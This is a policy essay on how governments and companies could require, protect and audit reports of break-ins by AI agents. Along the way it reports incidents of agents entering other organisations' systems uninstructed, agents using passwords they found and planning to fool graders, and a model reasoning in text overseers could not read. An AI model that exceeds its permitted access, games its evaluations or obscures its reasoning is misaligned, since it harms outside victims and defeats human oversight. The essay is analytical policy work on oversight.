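Mayer Brown lists breach notices, regulatory investigations, contract claims and third-party claims among the possible results of an agent's failure. National Law Review expects the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. A company that disclosed where it departed from the guidance could therefore help to prove its own negligence. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so it may soon have public shareholders who could also sue.

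Companies try to limit this risk through legal privilege. Privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and a related American rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A trace would normally have no protection, because the harness records it in the ordinary course of business before any lawyer is involved. An expert's analysis of the trace may be protected if the expert wrote it to help the lawyers.

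The October guidance does not mention privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to run investigations and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A lawyer's involvement does not always keep a report private. After hackers stole data on about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs a report that its lawyers had commissioned from an outside security firm. The bank already had a contract with the firm for this kind of work, and it had sent the report to about 50 employees and four regulators. In 2015, a court let Target, a retail chain, keep most of its lawyers' material about a breach private because the company had run two investigations, an ordinary one and another for its lawyers.

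Relying on legal privilege can make security worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who handle breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements or write a final report, and restrict who inside the company may learn the findings. If AI developers copy this practice, they may keep the records of an attack but never write down what those records mean.

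American courts also make it risky for companies to show privileged documents to the government. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that once a company gives a privileged document to one agency, it can no longer withhold that document from private plaintiffs. A developer that shared its lawyers' analysis with NIST could therefore have to hand it over in private lawsuits.

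One reply is that companies ought to bear some of these costs. A business should be able to recover its loss when an agent damages it, but the wholesaler's supplier cannot sue anyone until it learns whose agent signed in. If the company responsible stays silent, the victim bears the cost instead. Disclosure may also cost companies less than they fear. Hugging Face, for example, was not suing OpenAI.

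### What a safe harbour could promise

A safe harbour is a legal promise that what a company reports will not be used against it in specified ways. There are several kinds, so a company that knows only that a law has a safe harbour knows little about how it would be protected.

| Promise | What it prevents | What remains possible | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use in enforcement | A regulator fines the company on the strength of its own report | The regulator builds a case from other evidence | CIRCIA, the law on critical infrastructure |
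| No use in civil suits | A plaintiff puts the report before a court | The plaintiff obtains the trace and questions staff | CIRCIA |
| No waiver of privilege | A plaintiff argues that filing a document ended its privilege | The plaintiff obtains documents that never had privilege | The 2015 Act described below |
| No liability for sharing | A customer sues because the company passed on information | The victim sues over the break-in itself | The 2015 Act |

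CIRCIA's protection against civil suits is a good model because it is narrow. Courts may not admit a report as evidence, or make a company hand over drafts and notes that it wrote solely to prepare the report. Plaintiffs can still obtain documents created for any other reason. Under a similar rule, a developer could write a candid report without it being used as evidence against them, and the victim could still demand the trace and the on-call staff's messages.

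The promise should not extend to the trace, because a company could then protect its most damaging records by attaching them to a report, leaving the victim worse off than if nobody had reported anything. The promise should also lapse if the company files late, leaves out what it knows or lies. Aviation's reporting scheme for pilots has similar conditions, including a ten-day filing limit. A company that reported candidly could still have to pay for the damage, which seems right.

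SAFE, the industry's own proposal for companies to share reports of agent incidents, offers no formal safe harbour, Axios reports, although members would have to keep prompts, traces, tool calls and credentials. The alliance behind it is relying on security teams' habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but that may change once companies have to file reports. A private group could not bind regulators or courts in any case. At most, it could offer an agreement among members not to use reports against each other.

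### The 2015 Act

The closest American precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the agency CISA). Companies had been reluctant to share information about attacks for fear of lawsuits, so Congress protected those that did. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify things such as a method of attack, a security flaw or the harm an attack caused.

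*Protection from liability* (2024), a provision of the U.S. Code, bars lawsuits against private companies for sharing or receiving indicators in the way the Act sets out, or for monitoring systems under it. The Act creates no duty to share. Other provisions, in the text on GovInfo, exempt indicators from public records laws, let competitors exchange them without breaking antitrust law, and preserve privilege and trade secret protection when a company gives indicators to the federal government.

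The Act would have helped OpenAI only moderately in July. Tool calls that showed how the agents got into Hugging Face would probably count as indicators. The engineers' instructions to the agents and the staff's reasons for letting an earlier run continue are harder to classify that way, because nobody needs them to recognise the attack.

Congress wrote the Act, like CIRCIA, for victims and bystanders, and its protections also have gaps for a company whose own agent broke in. The Act stops regulators from using indicators to police a company's "lawful activities", but breaking into somebody's servers may not be lawful. Federal prosecutors may use indicators to pursue several kinds of crime, including computer fraud. The ban on lawsuits covers only the act of sharing, so Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in.

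Even this limited protection is days from expiring. The Act was due to run out on 30 September 2025. It lapsed that autumn during a government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Temporary funding bills revived it each time, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he would support one if it also barred the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

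Congress could renew the Act sooner through the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep this provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began moving a funding bill that may include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune said the parties were still negotiating, so it is unclear whether the extension will survive.

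The lapses provide a little evidence about how much a safe harbour matters. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. Companies that already trust each other apparently keep sharing for a while without legal cover. AI developers are much less used to sharing with each other, so they may resemble the newcomers more. Daniel also thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would benefit from an update that included distillation attacks.

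### Flaws that nobody has fixed

A published trace could show attackers how to repeat an intrusion, how the victim's network was laid out and which actions the monitoring had missed. Delangue was willing to have the traces of the attack on his company released, but he could not agree on behalf of the four other services whose accounts OpenAI's agents had entered.

Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a date for publishing the details, so that the maker can prepare a fix first. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If they produce a fix in time, it waits another 30 days so that users can install it. For flaws that attackers are already using, it allows only seven days.

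A fixed publication date matters as much as the waiting period before it, because a software maker that could delay publication indefinitely would have less reason to hurry. According to Project Zero, makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Other things also changed over those years, so the deadline may not explain all of the drop.

In 2025 Project Zero also began to announce which product a flaw affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical detail, within about a week of reporting the flaw. The same approach would suit attacks by agents. The October guidance already supports the private part of coordinated disclosure, because it recommends that operators fix or report any flaw their agent exploited before restarting the agent.

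An agent may exploit flaws in several companies' software, so the full trace has to wait for the slowest fix unless it is released in parts. It is also unclear whether the limit should be seven days or 90. The agent has already exploited the flaw, which favors seven days, but if it did so during a test, criminals may not know about it.

Some problems that traces reveal have no quick fix. If a model tends to try any password it finds, its developer may need months of further training to reduce that tendency. If the model is open-weight, the developer also cannot recall the copies already in use. Delaying disclosure of such problems achieves little, and early disclosure does some good because businesses can stop leaving passwords where agents will find them.

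Companies may also end up training later models on published traces. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on documents that merely described a model cheating on its tasks could make it cheat more, although ordinary later training removed the most severe behaviour. Traces in which agents plan to fool a grader are the same kind of text. A publisher can add a marker to request that developers leave the traces out of their training data, but developers can ignore it.

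It is unknown how much a published trace would help an attacker. A worked example would help less capable attackers more than capable ones, who may already have a model that can find similar flaws. Few defenders need the method on the first day, and those who do can get it privately, so waiting to publish the trace until the flaw is fixed does very little harm.

### Which costs argue against keeping the record?

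Most of these costs depend on who receives a record. Only a few arise as soon as the record exists.

| Material | Main cost | Does confidential handling meet it? | Is there a case for not keeping it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and harness design | Rivals copy them | Yes | No, the company has them anyway |
| Reasoning from a company's own tests | Rivals train on it | Mostly, if few copies leave the company | Weak |
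| An unfixed flaw | Attackers use it | Yes, until the fix | No, the software's maker needs the details |
| Data taken from a victim | A second leak | Partly | Strong for the data, weak for the fact that the agent read it |
| Customers' prompts and files | Exposure of people with no part in the incident | Partly, because courts can order the company to produce them | Strong |
| The company's account of its own mistakes | Lawsuits and fines | No, it needs a safe harbour | Only from the company's point of view |

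Even if a report stays out of public records, a court can still demand the trace behind it, so a company that fears being sued has a motive to keep no trace. That is a reason to require companies to keep logs rather than excuse them from doing so.

The harness or a later clean-up can replace stolen data in a trace with a label and a count, such as "312 rows from a customer table". An investigator would still know what the agent had read, and the victim has the original data if it needs to check.

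Customers' text is the difficult part, because it is private from the moment the company stores it, and a court may override a promise of confidentiality. But customers were not involved in most of the uninstructed attacks described here. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, Anthropic's tests and the AI Security Institute's tests were all working for the organisations that ran them. A rule requiring full traces only from developers' and testers' own runs would have covered all four without anyone having to store customers' messages.

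Agents that customers run will cause incidents too, and a sensible rule would require less in those cases, such as keeping a list of tool calls after the session's text is deleted. If a hospital's agent misbehaved and nobody noticed for a year, investigators might never learn why, but that is probably worth accepting to protect patients' records.

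## Should reporting be compulsory, and could it be enforced?

A company that reveals an attack by its own agent bears most of the burden of disclosure, while other laboratories and possible victims get most of the benefit. Supporters of a legal duty to report base their case on this imbalance. Opponents worry that mandatory reports would be slower and less frank than voluntary ones.

### The case for a duty

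Suppose two laboratories each find that an agent has broken into a stranger's server, and only one discloses it. That laboratory can expect hostile headlines, questions from politicians and perhaps a lawsuit, while the other looks safer than it is.

In September, after the Hugging Face breach, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and complained that it had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group wants a court order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI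 says the case has no merit.

Some laboratories have disclosed incidents voluntarily. Anthropic did so within days of searching its old tests, but OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced the July attack and started looking for the culprit. Voluntary disclosure is harder to rely on when no outsider has noticed the break-in.

Private bargaining cannot solve this either. A customer can insist on a contract that promises notice of incidents, but the victim of an uninstructed attack usually has no contract with the company whose agent broke in, and cannot see that company's records. This seems the best reason for a law, because it holds even if every laboratory treats its own customers well.

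Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that policymakers do not know how many incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them publicly. He did not think Congress could rely on voluntary commitments alone, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, criticised the White House Accord, a one-page safety pledge that six technology companies had signed the day before. President Trump calls it "morally binding". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

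One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. He wants Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He objected to the scope of the July inquiry as well as its length. He said OpenAI had several groups of misbehaving agents but let METR examine only one. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he compares this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

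Some people in business also support mandatory incident reporting. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for it in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that suppliers fix problems earlier when they know their customers will have to disclose them. In the same article, Sean McGregor, who started a public database of AI incidents, warns that without official statistics, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one. If he is right, it is in careful laboratories' own interest to support a duty that binds everyone.

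### The case for voluntary exchange

Engineers who trust each other can pass on a vague suspicion in an afternoon, as long as the law does not treat it as a report. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of its models' dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing new threats, according to Axios. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, asked Congress to update information-sharing law and give operators a clearer federal contact during attacks. These measures would help even without compulsory reporting, though they do not rule it out.

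In *Message Incoming*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a detailed voluntary scheme. Companies, researchers and the public would report AI incidents to a hub, probably at NIST because NIST is not a regulator. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get fuller access to everyone else's, which would give them a reason to contribute even if nobody could punish them for staying out. The proposal also includes protection for whistleblowers, so Croxton and colleagues evidently did not expect companies to volunteer everything.

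Another argument for voluntary exchange is that facts change faster than statutes, while companies can revise their own rules in weeks. The definition that three states share, for example, probably misses the Hugging Face breach. In mid-September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But a company that writes its own framework also decides what counts as an incident.

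Arnold and Llerena draw the opposite conclusion from the pace of change. In their essay for the Institute for Law & AI, they argue that mandatory reporting matters more while best practice and political consensus are still forming, because real incidents are a way to learn. The two arguments can be reconciled if a legislature imposes a duty to report and, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, leaves the details to an agency.

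Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can backfire and produce little useful information. He also expects reports to lead to lawsuits, but he would accept a narrower approach to critical incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, replied that a company that learns from reported incidents has evidence that it acted reasonably. But a report can equally help a plaintiff prove that a company did not fix the problem.

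Jeanmarie would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near-misses. The split is sensible, but her mandatory list dates from December 2025 and would not have covered any of the break-ins described here.

Several Republicans at the hearing said that the United States must not fall behind China. Joni Ernst of Iowa argued that China would not pause if America did. This argument applies much more to proposals to slow development than to reporting, which requires few engineers. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about options for incident reporting, so the parties may be closer on this than on AI regulation generally.

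The White House has moved between voluntary and mandatory reporting. On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary Accord. Ten days later his Super Intelligence Force called reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Force said nothing about monitoring or sanctions. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said it was considering mandatory reporting because Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The Force's recommendations are due by about 1 February 2027.

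Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the Force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. By contrast, LaCasse reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, plan a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. Heavier liability would help victims recover their losses, but it would also give any company that did not expect to be caught more reason not to report.

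### When silence pays

A laboratory's incentive to report an attack depends heavily on the chance that somebody would otherwise discover it. Suppose a laboratory learns that its agent broke into a stranger's database, and the owner has not noticed. Reporting would cost the laboratory $2 million in compensation, legal fees and lost business. If it keeps quiet, it pays the same $2 million plus a fine, but only if somebody finds out.

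The average cost of staying silent is the chance of discovery multiplied by the sum of the $2 million and the fine. The table compares a fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, with a fine of $20 million.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence, $1 million fine | Average cost of silence, $20 million fine | Certain cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60,000 | $440,000 | $2 million |
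| 10% | $300,000 | $2.2 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $11 million | $2 million |
| 70% | $2.1 million | $15.4 million | $2 million |

With the $1 million fine, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 67 per cent. With the larger fine, that threshold is about 9 per cent. Angry customers can cost a laboratory more than either fine. If exposure of a cover-up also cost it $30 million in lost contracts, the threshold with the $1 million fine would fall to about 6 per cent.

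Daily fines encourage prompt reporting, but they can discourage a company that has already delayed from reporting at all. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day. If a reporting law imposed that amount, a laboratory that reported an attack after 30 days would pay $62 million. If it stayed silent and faced a 10 per cent chance of exposure on day 90, its average fine would be only $18.2 million. A much lower penalty for late but voluntary reports would avoid this problem.

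### Companies that do not look

A duty to report only what a company has detected can also give it a financial reason to look less. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the same laboratory's old records contain an unnoticed break-in. A search would cost $500,000 and would certainly find it. Reporting it would cost another $2 million, so searching would cost $900,000 on average. If the laboratory does not search, there is a one in ten chance that outsiders will expose any break-in. Exposure would also cost it $2 million, but it would pay no fine because it did not know. Not searching would therefore cost only $40,000 on average.

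A separate duty to monitor changes the result. If failing to search carried a fine of $10 million and auditors caught the failure one time in ten, not searching would cost a company $1.04 million on average, and searching would be cheaper. The calculation leaves out conscience, professional pride and fear of a worse incident later. These motives presumably also led Anthropic to search its old tests, but a law cannot count on every company having them.

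The duty would have to define adequate monitoring. According to National Law Review, the federal guidance of October recommends giving agents a strict list of permitted network addresses and routing their traffic through a monitored gateway. Any attempt to reach another address then leaves a record for review. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the September hearing that agents do too much work, too quickly, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A rule therefore also needs a way to test the monitoring systems.

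One way to estimate how many incidents a company misses is to plant harmless imitations. If an auditor plants 20 and the company finds 15, its monitoring catches roughly three in four. If the company has also reported nine real incidents, the true number is probably about 12. Twenty is a small sample, and real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, but even a rough detection rate would help officials tell a company that has few incidents from one that fails to notice them.

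### Criminals and the companies that host them

Criminals will not file reports. Google's June 2026 testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee describes a group with suspected links to China that used agents and open-source tools against technology companies in Asia. Gaudette's example, according to Liu, is an attacker who used AI guidance in a failed attempt to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. A duty on operators would not have produced a report in either case. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), adds that people can use and modify open models without anyone monitoring them.

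Some law-abiding companies may still hold evidence, but what they can see depends on the service they provide. A company that only offers an open-weight model for download knows little about how people use it. A company that runs the model on its own servers and rents out access can see the instructions and replies, as Anthropic could in the GTG-1002 campaign. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines can see who pays, when the machines run and which addresses they contact, but it would have to search its customers' private files to see a trace.

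The duties could reflect these differences. A company that runs models for others could have to report any intrusion it detects and keep the relevant records. A cloud provider could have to know who its customers are and preserve their records when a victim complains. Requiring the provider to monitor everything its customers do would expose the activity of millions of innocent users to catch a few attackers.

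A US proposal offers some precedent for involving cloud providers. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024), the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies tell the government when foreign customers trained powerful models that could be used maliciously. The department does not seem to have finished that rule. Attacks need far less computing power than training, so a rule with a similar computing threshold would miss nearly all of them.

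Hosts' duties would have limited reach, because attackers can use stolen accounts, choose a host in a country without such a law, or run a smaller model on their own computer. In Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), Josh Gottheimer promises that his Stop Rogue AI Act will improve identification of agents. This would help mainly with honest operators, since criminals would have no reason to follow the bill's standards, though a company could refuse entry to any agent that did not identify itself.

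Police action remains the main remedy for deliberate attacks. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate cases against states, criminal organisations and others who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will depend heavily on victims' reports, which cyber incident rules already require from many organisations.

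### One attack, several countries

The Medicare break-in had an American operator and an Australian victim. A law requiring reports only to the operator's own government would have left Services Australia dependent on American officials to pass on the warning. The simplest remedy is to make the operator notify the victim directly, in any country. The operator usually knows which system its agent entered, even if it does not know which foreign agency handles such reports.

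Australia could also impose its own duty on any company that sells AI services there, as the EU does with its AI Act. OpenAI would have good reason to obey, because it could lose its Australian customers. A small foreign contractor with no business in Australia could ignore the rule, and Australian regulators would have trouble collecting a fine.

Getting access to records is even harder. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Australia and the United States have both joined, lets one country ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the first country prepares a formal request for the data. But the convention serves criminal investigations. If nobody told the agent to attack, there may be no suspect and possibly no crime, so the police may have no basis for a request. Countries would need a separate agreement for uninstructed attacks. It might give the victim's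 government a right to the relevant part of the trace, as the aviation treaty gives investigators a right to the flight recorder.

If each country writes its own rule, the operator of an agent that enters systems in six countries could have to file six forms by six deadlines while its staff should be warning victims. Governments could agree to accept one common form for the first report and ask their own questions later.

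### Who would read the reports?

An agency needs money and specialists to use the reports it receives. Croxton and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their voluntary hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. For comparison, the programme to implement CIRCIA, which includes writing a compulsory rule, received $73.9 million in the 2024 financial year.

Suppose a hub had $10 million and spent half of it on 20 analysts, each costing $250,000 and working 1,600 hours a year. If a simple form took two hours to process and a serious case with full traces took 1,000, they could handle 30 serious cases and 1,000 forms a year. That would be enough for the incidents now public, but not for a rule that made every small misstep by an agent reportable.

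Hiring may be harder than funding, because people who can read agents' traces can earn far more at the laboratories. CISA, the agency that would receive many of these reports, lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. Reports also need a response, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency one, so an official who receives an alarming report may not know whom to alert. Any warnings that follow may go to organisations that cannot act on them. Gaudette told senators that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks.

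More staff will not help if the records become unreadable. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told the hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in non-English text that people could not fully understand. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet. An agency could still check which systems an AI agent entered, but would find it harder to learn why it did so.

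### Checking that companies comply

Audits are the most familiar way to check compliance. The Accord commits its signatories to controls against hacking by their models (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). They have promised to appoint external auditors by the end of this year, and an independent board is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). A House bill would go further by requiring security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)).

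An auditor looking for unreported attacks should examine the alerts that a company dismissed, because break-ins are so rare that a random sample of all runs would probably contain none. If 50 of a company's 5,000 dismissed alerts were dismissed wrongly, a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. The auditor needs to choose the sample, since a company that chose it could leave out the wrongly dismissed alerts.

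A reporting law could let officials inspect a company when they have reason to suspect that it failed to report an incident. It could borrow these powers from the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials use operational data, site visits and forensic reviews to check whether a company had obeyed an emergency order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Hobbhahn proposed more continuous oversight, in which independent researchers would work inside each developer with the same access as employees. They would be well placed to notice incidents the company had not reported, but their contracts would have to allow them to disclose what they found.

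Employees may know about incidents that no auditor thinks to look for, and some OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks. California's SB 53 already protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities that their employer has broken the act. That protection is narrow, because companies don't have to report attacks that fall outside the act's definition, and an engineer who sees one may not be among the staff it protects. A broader law would cover contractors and anyone else who saw the evidence.

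Officials could also compare victims' reports with operators' reports. Suppose that in one year victims report 40 intrusions by AI agents, operators report 60, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. Operators would then have reported 30 per cent of the intrusions that victims noticed. If they were equally likely to report intrusions that victims missed, there would have been about 200 incidents in all.

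That estimate has two weaknesses. Noisy attacks are easier for both sides to notice, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Criminals also cause some of the 28 intrusions that no operator reported, so a missing report does not prove that a company broke the law. Officials could still send the time and network address of each unmatched intrusion to the large developers and hosts, and require them to search their records.

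That search works only if the records exist. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in an abstract for a workshop whose programme NIST (2026) published. Tamper-evident logging would reveal later changes to a log, but not a run that nobody logged. An auditor could look for unlogged runs by comparing the logged ones with the company's computing bills, because even an unlogged agent uses processor time that somebody has to pay for.
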